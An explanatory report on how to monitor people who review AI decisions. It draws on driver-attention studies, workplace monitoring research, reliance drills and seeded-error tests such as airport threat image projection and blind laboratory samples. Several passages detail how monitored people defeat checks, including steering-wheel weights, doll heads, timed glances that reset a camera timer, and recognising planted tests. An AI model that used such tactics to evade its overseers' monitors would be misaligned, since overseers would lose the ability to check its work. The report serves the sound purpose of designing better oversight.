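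Requiring a reason for every decision would remove the imbalance between accepting and overriding, but it would take far more time. If a reviewer overrides two claims in a hundred, writing reasons for the overrides takes her six minutes, and writing reasons for every decision takes five hours. At least some of that time would probably come out of reading the claims. The employer could instead wait until she has decided and ask for a reason on a random tenth of her decisions, whether she accepted or overrode the AI. Either choice would then add 18 seconds on average, or about half an hour per hundred claims. If the employer needs a reason for every override, perhaps because the claimant is entitled to one, it can reduce her workload by three minutes each time, but it would have to watch for tired reviewers who override the AI to get a break.

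Targets for the override rate create the same problem more directly. If the AI is wrong about 2% of claims and the employer wants at least 5% overridden, even a perfect reviewer has to reject three correct decisions in every hundred. If the employer caps overrides at 1%, she has to let half the errors through. Any fixed target also becomes outdated when the developer improves the AI or the claims change. In Colorado, where a decision that departs from the AI's output counts as evidence of real review, employers have some reason to favour a minimum override rate.

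A manager can treat a sudden change in the override rate as a reason to look more closely. If a caseworker who usually overrides 3% of decisions overrides none for a month, the AI may have improved or she may have stopped checking. Her manager should have someone re-examine a sample of her cases. The sample has to include both decisions she accepted and decisions she overrode, because if the manager questions only the overrides, the caseworker will soon learn that it is safer to agree.

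## Attention checks on drivers who supervise automated steering

Drivers of cars with *partial driving automation* supervise a machine, unlike umpires and colonoscopy doctors. The car steers and adjusts its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when the automation fails. Throughout the trip, sensors check whether the driver seems to be paying attention. Driving is therefore one of the few settings where people are continuously monitored while they oversee an automated system.

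### From a reminder to a lockout

The attention check in Autopilot on a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was typical. A sensor in the steering wheel measured *torque*, or turning force, and the software treated a slight turn as a sign that a hand was on the wheel. If it detected no turn, the central screen showed a grey icon, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could clear this reminder by nudging the wheel or rolling a dial on it.

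A driver who did nothing for about 15 seconds usually got a red icon and a tone, and then two tones. Then a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed, and Autopilot stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip. Other systems use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head, either instead of measuring steering-wheel torque or in addition to it.

### What new Tesla drivers learned in a month

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 volunteers who had never used partial automation. MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, ran the study jointly. Each volunteer spent a month driving a Tesla Model 3 fitted with extra cameras. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot engaged and received 3,858 warnings, 98% of which never went beyond the first silent reminder.

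| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a reminder that went no further | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Warnings that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The video of these drivers does not show the large improvement in attention that a dashboard of only escalations and lockouts would suggest. Around reminders that did not escalate, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The share they spent on phones, food and other activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. They also spent 9 points more of their time looking down or over their shoulders, but 8 points less looking at the car's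 screen, so the time they spent watching the road probably changed little.

The reminders took drivers' eyes off the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a reminder. This fell to 56% while the reminder was showing, because they were looking at the screen where it appeared, and rose to 74% afterwards. Drivers had no hands on the wheel 48% of the time before a reminder and 35% afterwards. Other activities barely changed, from 26% to 23%.

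Drivers were partly learning how the sensor worked. It does not register a resting hand unless the hand turns the wheel a little, and about half the reminders appeared while the driver had a hand there. Even a conscientious driver therefore has to learn to nudge the wheel. Learning this may also explain why reminders became shorter although drivers took just as long to put a hand back on the wheel. They probably got better at knowing which movement would clear the reminder.

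A driver can use the same nudge to stay on a phone longer. The figures in the table imply that warnings that began with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, while those that began with no hands on the wheel rose from about 50 to 190. The fall could mean that drivers had learned to nudge, or simply that they held the wheel less. The rise is harder to explain by a confusing sensor, but it could reflect either growing trust in Autopilot or a plan to get around the monitoring.

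The timing of drivers' behavior after a warning is better evidence of strategy. Those who let go of the wheel did so about 1.1 seconds sooner in week 4 than in week 1. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had found "windows of opportunity" between the warnings. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), its president, David Harkey, says the result is unsurprising if drivers learn from the system that paying attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

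One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts mostly reflects that driver's behavior. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on, two of them after two seconds. Mueller and colleagues see the lockouts as an effective deterrent to misuse. But in eight of the nine lockouts with usable video of the driver's hands, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder appeared, so confusion about the sensor may have contributed.

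The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and all were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot. It had no comparison group without reminders. The researchers analysed behaviour only around the warnings, so they cannot say how attentive the drivers were for the rest of the trip. About a third of the warnings also lacked usable data on where the driver was looking. Tesla did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor Autopilot drivers, so drivers may behave differently in newer cars. The study did not measure how often drivers missed a hazard, which is the closest equivalent to a reviewer's catch rate.

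### The companion study of Volvo drivers

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 volunteers who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system also relied on a torque sensor. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The first drove before either update, the second after an update to the steering, and the third after Volvo had also added more urgent colours and sounds to the reminders.

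The table shows how much of their highway driving time drivers spent on activities such as handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating or grooming.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Unassisted, weeks 1–2 | Unassisted, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| After the steering update | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
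| After both updates | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

The first two groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first but more distracted by the end, apparently because their caution wore off. The third group was distracted about a third of the time from the start, despite having the most insistent reminders.

Those reminders may still have had some effect on how long drivers took their hands off the wheel. In the first group, the average stretch of hands-free driving with Pilot Assist grew from 5.4 seconds to 11.1, while in the third it stayed at about 4. A warning to hold the wheel could well shorten those stretches without getting drivers to put down their phones.

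However, software wasn't the only difference between the groups, because the researchers recruited the third group for its regular highway driving and gave it training that emphasised the benefits of automation. Some of the figures also come from very little driving. The second group used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes of the highway driving analysed in weeks 3 and 4, so its 24.7% represents roughly nine minutes of distraction. The Volvo study supports the finding that drivers do other things while the car steers, but it can't show what better reminders would achieve.

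### Devices that imitate an attentive driver

A torque sensor cannot distinguish a hand from anything else that pulls on the wheel. Sellers have marketed weights to take the place of a hand, and Reagan and colleagues cite interviews in which some Tesla owners described defeating the sensors. Drivers in Mueller's study cleared 126 of the warnings with a knee or another part of the body.

Camera monitoring has led some drivers to fake attention in new ways. InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* reports that a doll's head can make a Tesla's monitoring system register an attentive driver. Using one is purely strategic compliance, since its only purpose is to fool the system.

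American regulators have acted against individual products. In 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told a company to stop selling its steering-wheel weight. But the United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring.

A national standard for assisted driving will take effect in China on 1 January 2027. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that it covers systems from basic lane-keeping to navigation-assisted driving, with rules on how they interact with drivers and what data they record. 车德钢 (2026), a columnist on the Chinese website Sina, writes in *脱手五秒就报警* ("An alarm after five seconds hands-off") that cars will have to monitor drivers' hands and eyes, and that drivers will not be able to switch off either check. Drivers will get a reminder after five seconds with their hands off the wheel, and a stronger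 warning if they don't respond. The stronger warning comes at ten seconds, according to 陈 (2026) in *智驾新国标明年落地*.

Three escalated warnings within 30 minutes will disable the system for at least half an hour. A driver who covers the camera will lose automatic lane changes.

During the October 2026 national holiday, Chinese police in several places checked for steering-wheel weights at toll stations. The penalty was 200 yuan and three licence points. 车德钢 also describes a case that China's Supreme People's Court published as guidance in February. A drunk driver had turned on the assistance system, fitted a device to evade its checks and gone to sleep in the passenger seat. He was convicted of dangerous driving.

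The rule about repeated warnings may miss the behaviour that Mueller and colleagues observed. By the fourth week, their drivers triggered a first reminder about every three miles but an escalated warning only about every 670 miles. A limit on escalated warnings would rarely have affected them, though the separate check on their eyes might have. Mueller and colleagues suggest that systems could also take account of how often a driver triggers reminders during a trip and what the driver does after clearing them.

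### What a camera adds and what it misses

A camera comes closer than a torque sensor to measuring whether a driver is paying attention, because a driver has to look at the road to see a hazard. It can flag someone who holds the wheel correctly while reading a phone in their lap. But a camera-based check can still pass a distracted driver, as two fatal crashes in 2024 showed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but cannot regulate carmakers. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) covers two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at over 70 miles an hour, killing three people in total. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. It issued a warning when a driver looked away from the road for more than five seconds straight.

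In San Antonio, the driver spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the car's central screen. The driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look glanced back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road restarted the five-second warning timer. Under such a rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2, and so spend 96% of the time looking away without getting a warning.

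The software could instead add up the time a driver spends looking away from the road. With a limit of three seconds in any five, it would have warned the San Antonio driver at least 1.6 seconds before impact. That may have been too late to prevent this crash, but the same limit would also detect the driver in the 4.8-second example. NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers about short distractions that accumulate over a longer period.

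The Philadelphia crash exposed another weakness in the camera system, which could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object in the same line of sight. A driver could therefore look at a phone held there without triggering a warning. The NTSB concluded that the driver had probably been using her phone. She was also impaired by alcohol, which the system was not designed to detect, and was driving about 27 miles an hour over the speed limit.

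Better software may be able to recognise a phone, but it is much harder to tell whether a driver looking at the road is thinking about it. Mueller and colleagues note that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. The NTSB's two cases don't show whether cameras prevent more crashes than torque sensors do, because investigators only examined trips that ended in a crash.

### How far this applies at a desk

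Suppose a benefits office's review software shows a "still reviewing?" button whenever a caseworker has not touched her mouse for a minute. She will soon learn to move the mouse every 50 seconds. A careful caseworker reading a long letter has to do this as often as a colleague watching a film, so the movement is very weak evidence that either is reviewing. If the office counts missed prompts, its figures will improve as both learn the interval. The button may also interrupt the careful caseworker's reading, much as Tesla's reminder drew drivers' eyes to the screen.

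Unpredictable prompts are harder to game. If they appear at random, once a minute on average, and a claims reviewer has ten seconds to respond, she has a 28% chance of missing one if she leaves her desk for 30 seconds. But she can still sit at her desk and click each prompt without reading the claim, unless the prompt asks for a detail from it, as the form that required the employment dates did.

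A driver who misses a hazard may die, while a caseworker who misses an error usually harms a stranger. If drivers look away despite that danger, reviewers may well do so too. But crashes are rare enough that drivers may not feel the risk on an ordinary trip, and a caseworker may worry more about a manager who reads her log every week than a driver does about crashing. The volunteers in the Tesla study had no such manager, and the main penalty for ignoring a warning was losing Autopilot.

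That penalty also works differently in an office. A driver who loses Autopilot has to steer, which brings some attention back to the road. A caseworker who loses access to the AI's recommendations has to decide claims herself, which could restore her scrutiny if she has time. If her daily quota stays the same, she may rush through the claims instead.

The largest difference is probably that a driver may have only seconds to react to a road hazard, while a benefit claim stays on the screen. A caseworker can look away for a minute and still find the error. Tracking her eyes continuously would record many harmless lapses, and would not show whether she had compared the right dates before she decided.

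## When monitoring did improve the work

In the Indian state of Rajasthan, the charity Seva Mandir ran village schools with one teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher stayed away. When researchers visited in August 2003, 44% of the teachers were absent. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports that teachers' attendance and pupils' test scores rose after the charity gave cameras to 57 randomly chosen schools.

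### Cameras in village schools

A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The camera stamped the date and time, and a seal would have shown any tampering. A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers in the 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' attendance, plus 50 for each additional day, to a maximum of about 1,300.

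The researchers checked attendance independently of the photographs by sending someone to every school once a month without warning. They told the teachers that Seva Mandir would not see the results. Over 30 months, the visitors found an absence rate of 21% among teachers with cameras and 42% among the others, so pupils in the camera schools got about 36% more days of school. After a year, test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the camera schools, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

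Teachers rarely cheated. The researchers could compare a visit with the photographs on 1,337 school days, and the two agreed on 80% of them. On 13%, the visitor found the school open but the photographs didn't qualify, often because they were less than five hours apart. On only 4%, the photographs qualified even though the teacher was away in the middle of the day.

A photograph shows only that a teacher is present, but the visitors also noted whether the teacher was talking to the children. In open schools, teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching as teachers without them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the main burden of the job was giving up the day, and that teaching took little extra effort once the teacher was there. Reviewing an AI's decisions is different, because opening a benefit claim takes a caseworker almost no effort and most of the work is in reading it.

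The scheme changed pay as well as monitoring, and the researchers used the monthly pay cycle to separate their effects. Suppose a teacher has worked only five days by the 21st day of a 26-day working month. She can reach ten at most, so she will earn 500 rupees that month whether or not she comes in again, though the camera still records her absences. When a new month started and attendance could again raise their pay, attendance jumped among teachers in that position but not among those who had already been earning the bonus. Duflo and colleagues also built a model of the teachers' choices. With the bonus set to zero, it closely predicted attendance in the schools without cameras, so the money may explain the whole effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence for paying people based on a sound measure, but much weaker evidence for monitoring alone.

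Seva Mandir kept the cameras and the bonus. After four years, attendance was 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the others, so the gap had shrunk by about half.

### Badges that recorded hand-washing

Hospital staff often fail to clean their hands before touching a patient, even though they know it prevents infections. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 hospital units where more than 5,200 caregivers wore electronic badges, with data covering up to three and a half years. Because the units started using the badges at different times, the study could separate the badges' effect from general trends in hand hygiene.

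Hand-washing compliance rose from an average of about 40% before the badges to about 55%, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment*. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that workers without badges did not change their habits. Use of the dispensers grew until the 20th month and then declined. After three years it had fallen to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still well above the level before monitoring began.

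The system could verify rather little. Relias Media's *Hand washing compliance declines at the end of hospital workers shift* explains that units attached to the soap and sanitiser dispensers read each worker's badge, and that the worker had to use a dispenser within a set number of seconds of entering or leaving a patient's room. This shows that someone wearing the badge triggered the dispenser at about the right moment, but not that the person rubbed the sanitiser over both hands or touched nothing dirty on the way to the bed. Some systems also record how long the worker stays at the dispenser, according to RFID Journal's *RFID Helps Hospitals Clean Up Their Act*, but a worker can stand there without washing.

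Even so, this sensor was probably a better measure than most, because faking hand cleaning saved only a few seconds. A nurse who wanted only the credit still had to walk to the dispenser and press it, and the only step she could skip was rubbing in the sanitiser.

Nobody checked the counts of dispenser use against anything else, which weakens the study. The researchers analysed data from the company that sold the system and did not visit the hospitals. The counts also cannot show whether fewer patients caught infections.

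Even with monitoring, hand-washing compliance fell from 43% at the start of a 12-hour shift to 35% at the end, the same research team found in a related study of 4,157 caregivers that also used badge data. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that a nurse may have up to 100 occasions to wash in one shift. At 20 seconds each, 100 washes would take about 33 minutes, which the schedule has to allow for.

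### After the monitoring stops

Nine of the units stopped monitoring individuals but went on counting how often people used the dispensers. Compliance in those units dropped below its level before the badges arrived, a result that surprised Staats and colleagues. (UCLA Anderson Review puts the fall at 35 uses per bed per day to 28.4, but it gives 28.4 for a different average too, so one of those figures may be a misprint.)

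Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, offered an explanation in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Being watched may have replaced the staff's own reasons for washing their hands, leaving them with neither reason once the monitoring stopped. Economists call this *crowding out*. Dai added that the team had no data on what the staff were thinking. The nine units were not a random sample, so another possible explanation is that hospitals that abandoned the scheme were losing interest in hand hygiene altogether.

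When British family doctors stopped being paid for recorded care, much of the decline was probably in the recording rather than in the care itself. That can't explain the fall here, because the dispensers counted every use automatically before, during and after. The fall was small in scale, with nine units, but it was a fall in behaviour. An employer that switches off a dashboard after a six-month trial shouldn't assume that its AI reviewers will go back to checking as they did before. Although it is least likely to be paying attention after the trial, it would need to measure their catch rate again then.

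### Answering for accuracy

Experiments with simulated aircraft come closer to AI oversight, because the participants had to decide whether to believe a machine. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a study of 80 students who tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right.

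The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it gave correct directions 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

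Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) tested whether holding people accountable for their work reduces these errors. The researchers held some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups missed fewer events and followed fewer bad recommendations than students who were not held accountable. Holding students accountable for how fast they responded or how well they tracked the target did not have this benefit. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues' *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) had already linked a sense of accountability to less automation bias.

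This is about the most direct evidence available on overseers of automation who know they will be judged, and it is encouraging. It also suggests why so many dashboards produce disappointing results. A caseworker whose manager asks about her speed is accountable for the equivalent of the tracking task.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* offers similar evidence. In that experiment, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable.

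All these participants were students doing a short task for a researcher. Nobody's job depended on the result, and no one had months to learn what the judge would overlook.

### The audience matters

Accountability can also make judgement worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck in an interview for *The Atlantic* that accountability almost always changes how people decide, but that only carefully designed forms of it improve their thinking. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) propose a framework for predicting which forms reduce bias, which have no effect and which increase it.

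According to Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, cares more about how people reached a judgement than how it turned out, is reasonably well informed, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

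If the recruiter with the ranked list of 200 applicants learns only after approving it that she must explain her choices, she will probably look for ways to defend them. If she knows that her manager championed the ranking tool, the safest explanation is that the tool was right. Almog's freelancers had the opposite problem and rejected good advice because they thought relying on the AI would look bad. In both situations the reviewer can guess what the audience wants, and giving that answer is easier than thinking the case through.

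In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led these professionals, too, to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate.

The advice to focus on process is easy to misapply. In these experiments, a focus on process means that someone may ask how you weighed the evidence. In an office, it can become a form with a box for each step. The financial auditors who felt that inspection had them ticking boxes were accountable for process in this second sense. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter that reviews the experimental case for process accountability, also warns of blind spots in the research.

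### The average effect of monitoring

The cases where monitoring improved the work could be exceptions. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples of workers and experimental participants. The table gives the average correlation between electronic monitoring and each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

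| Outcome | All studies | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing online | 0.09 | Too few studies | Not reported separately |

Monitoring was not reliably associated with performance, whether measured by the quality or the quantity of work. The harms are small but more consistent. But most of the field studies did not assign monitoring at random, so some of the link with stress may arise because employers monitor jobs that were already stressful. Employers may also monitor more where people misbehave.

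Monitoring can improve performance in some workplaces and worsen it in others even when the average correlation between the two is near zero. From the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimate, the true correlation would lie between about −0.2 and 0.2 in most settings. *The Invisible Eye?*, for example, found that call-centre workers handled calls better when less time passed between assessments. They were scored on the quality of their calls, which is what the employer wanted.

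Siegel and colleagues also left out every study of hand hygiene because they considered it a single, well-defined behaviour, whereas most work has many parts. The badge results therefore weren't included in the average and don't contradict it. Checking an AI's decision on a benefit claim also has many parts, so the average is probably a better guide to it than the hospital results are.

Monitoring can backfire when people resent it. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one participant 120 points to share with a partner, who received two points for every one given up. The partner could first impose a minimum. People gave about 23 points on average when their partner left them free to choose, and 17.5 when the partner required at least 10. A minimum of 5 lowered the average more, from about 25 to 12. A minimum of 20 made little difference, because the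 extra points it forced the least generous people to give offset what the others held back.

Weak controls therefore had the worst results. A rule that every AI decision must stay open for at least five seconds could have the same drawback, since it signals distrust to careful reviewers and does almost nothing to improve the work of careless ones. But resentment may matter less outside the laboratory. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, by Landry, Lange and colleagues, found little sign of such costs in data from nearly 3,000 households. And a reviewer who knows that the law requires monitoring has less reason to take it personally than someone whose partner chose to impose it.

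### What separated the successes

In the schools, the hospitals and the student experiments, people could not save much effort by satisfying the measure without doing the work. Teachers had to be at school at the start and end of a five-hour day, and students were measured on the accuracy of their decisions. The work was also valuable in itself, since a school has to be open for children to learn there. And people had time to do it. Tennis officials, by contrast, have to call a ball almost as it lands, and Hawk-Eye reviews changed which mistakes they made more than they reduced the total.

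A study of airline pilots is harder to explain this way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots in a simulator with automation that sometimes failed. Telling some of them that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Yet accuracy matters more in a cockpit than in a student experiment and is no easier to fake, and the pilots could check the automation against other instruments.

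Perhaps years of training and licensing had already made professional pilots feel accountable, unlike students, so a researcher's instruction added little. The pilots who said they felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more, whichever group they were in. That fits the explanation, though careful pilots may simply be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable.

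If so, monitoring should do most for people who care least to begin with, but in the hospitals, units with higher compliance before the badges gained more from them. Those units still had plenty of room to improve, and the badges gave managers figures on individual workers to act on, which the pilots' employers did not get. A shared norm may also have to exist before measurement can reinforce it.

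A measure can also improve the work even if it is easy to fake. The Swiss colonoscopy doctors could have met the timing measure just by waiting, but they found more adenomas. People who want to do the job well may use a crude measure as a reminder, at least as long as nobody punishes them over it.

An employer deciding how to monitor reviewers therefore has reason to consider who they are. A radiologist with 20 years' experience probably resembles the pilots, and telling her that she is accountable for accuracy may change nothing. A temporary worker who approves claims for a contractor may be more like the students. Holding him accountable for accuracy could help a lot if someone can find out which of his decisions were wrong.

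## Planted errors and how reviewers learn to spot them

An employer that wants to hold reviewers accountable for accuracy needs some cases where it already knows the right answer, and planted errors provide them.

### How a seeded-error test works

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version for people who take advice from AI. In a *reliance drill*, an organisation secretly makes the AI's advice worse and sees whether the user follows it. The main example is a doctor who uses a language model to draft replies to patients' emails. The model would insert a small but medically important mistake into perhaps one draft in a thousand. If the doctor tried to send it, the system would stop the email and tell them what had happened.

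A benefits office could plant errors in a similar way. Someone on staff copies a claim that the AI decided correctly and changes one detail, such as moving the end of the claimant's job to March in the AI's summary when the payslips run until May. The error has to be serious enough to change the decision, and a careful caseworker has to be able to find it from the evidence on her screen. The altered claim then joins her queue at an unpredictable time. When she decides on it, the software holds back the letter and the payment, records whether she found the error, and returns the original claim for a proper review. The office also has to keep the altered copy out of the claimant's file, its own statistics and any data the developer uses to train the next version of the AI.

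The test's safety depends mostly on whether the office can hold back the decision. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills when an email is urgent. For nuclear command, they would run drills only in a separate training environment, never on a working system.

Leaving the claim open longer or writing a fuller reason improves the caseworker's result only if it helps her find the error. She could also improve it by rejecting more claims at random, but the office can mostly prevent this by asking her to say what is wrong with each claim she rejects, because she will rarely guess the right date.

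A failed drill doesn't by itself prove over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. They propose a trial that could measure it, in which about 150 medical students would answer 50–100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, another would get AI advice, and a third would get the same advice plus one or two drills with feedback. The trial would also show whether drills make people reject good advice. It is only a proposal, and AI companies do not seem to have published similar tests of their own reviewers.

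### How many seeds an employer needs

Whether a reviewer catches or misses a single seeded error is weak evidence of how well she reviews. If a caseworker misses 5% of seeded errors, her chance of catching all n of them is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 59 errors. To show with 95% confidence that she misses fewer than 5%, an office therefore needs her to catch 59 in a row, which takes about 30 working days at two a day.

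Good reviewers will often fail such a strict test. A caseworker who catches 98% of seeded errors has a 30% chance of catching all 59. If the office allows one miss, it needs 93 seeded errors for the same confidence, which would take 47 working days.

If one email in a thousand is a drill, a doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted replies a day would take 1,180 working days, or between four and five years, to encounter 59 drills. A hospital could still use drills that rare to learn how often its doctors miss planted mistakes on average, since 59 doctors with one drill each provide as many results as one doctor with 59. It would not learn which doctors miss them.

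Companies that pay online workers to label data have used seeds for years and call them *gold questions*. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Under that rule, a caseworker who decides 2,500 claims a month would get 50 seeds, or 2% of her work.

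### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports run seeded tests on a much larger scale. Screeners, who inspect X-ray images of baggage, hardly ever see a real bomb. *Threat image projection* software therefore inserts stored images of bombs, guns or knives into the X-rays of some passengers' bags, usually 1–4% of them. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the software immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the screener must inspect the bag again without the planted image, in case it contains a real threat.

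In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. A score's *reliability* is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is usually considered enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Decisions with consequences for an individual need at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images.

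Reliability changed with the number of images almost exactly as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = k·R / (1 + (k − 1)·R),

where R is the old reliability and k is the new number of images divided by the old number. If 100 seeds give 0.7, then 200 give 0.82 and 25 give only 0.37. An office that ranked its caseworkers on 25 seeds each would therefore be ranking them mostly by luck, if its seeds and caseworkers varied as much as the airport's.

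The airport's scores also became less informative over time. Screeners needed 93 images for a reliability of 0.7 in the first six months but 189 in the last six, because average scores had risen and more screeners scored near the top. They may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise the images, of which the airport had to replace only about a tenth each year. Buser and colleagues could not tell which, and neither could a manager who had only the scores on planted errors.

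The airport also measured detection separately, by having auditors try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these 1,184 covert tests. Those who scored higher on the planted images also did better in the covert tests, with each increase of one standard deviation in score multiplying the odds of finding the item by about 1.5. This is good evidence that planted images can measure real detection. But screeners scored higher on the planted images than in the covert tests, so a score of 90% did not mean that they would find 90% of real threats.

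Some planted images are easier to spot because they look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners inspect 600 planted images, which other screeners had rated for realism. About one in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or one lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Only the odd angles made threats measurably easier to find. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

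The flaws inflated scores only slightly, and airports could reduce them further. They appeared in about 45% of images of loose items in a tray but only 7% of images of bags, where the threat has more to blend in with. Planted errors are harder to make for office work. Software can paste a gun into an X-ray without changing anything else, but a false employment date may have to match a tax record, a letter and a bank statement before a caseworker will believe the claim is real.

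### Laboratories that know which sample is the test

Screeners know that some threats are planted, but not which ones. Medical laboratories often know which samples are tests, because an outside body sends them on an announced schedule. This is called *open* testing. In *blind* testing, the sample is disguised as a patient's.

Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing*, sent samples from the same batches to up to 42 American laboratories, both openly as tests and blind, so that the laboratories didn't know they were being tested. Results were outside the acceptable range for 17.7% of blind samples and 4.5% of open ones. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories took special care over the open samples. They also judged that most of the differences were too small to matter clinically, so routine work was less dangerous than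 the fourfold gap suggests.

People can take special care over a test without being dishonest about the result. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average, but measure an ordinary sample only once. Averaging four measurements halves the random error. The paper also mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories that stop all other work to handle a test sample. An open test can therefore show what a laboratory is capable of, but it is a poor guide to the laboratory's routine work. An office that announces a week of checks on its human reviewers of AI will have the same trouble interpreting a good result.

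Some of the gap between open and blind results can come from differences between the samples. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly et al., 1999) compared how often laboratories in New York State misidentified fungi in open tests and in disguised patient specimens. Error rates were similar for the common yeast *Candida albicans*, but significantly higher in the blind tests for several other fungi. The open tests used ideal specimens grown in the best conditions, which were probably easier to identify. The blood-lead comparison avoids this problem because both sets of samples came from the same batches.

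### Blind samples in Houston

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes in unusual detail how the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, disguises test samples as police evidence. Its quality division submitted 973 such samples between September 2015 and the end of 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them in that period, including 40 repeat firearms examinations that they knew were part of the programme. They recognised 51 of the other 861 as tests, or 5.9%.

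The quality division gave each invented suspect a name from a fake-name website, a real Houston street address and a case number from the police records system. For drink-driving tests, it bought blood with a known alcohol content and removed the supplier's labels. Several police officers let it submit requests in their names. It told the officer about each request, so that an analyst who rang with a question would not find out the case was invented.

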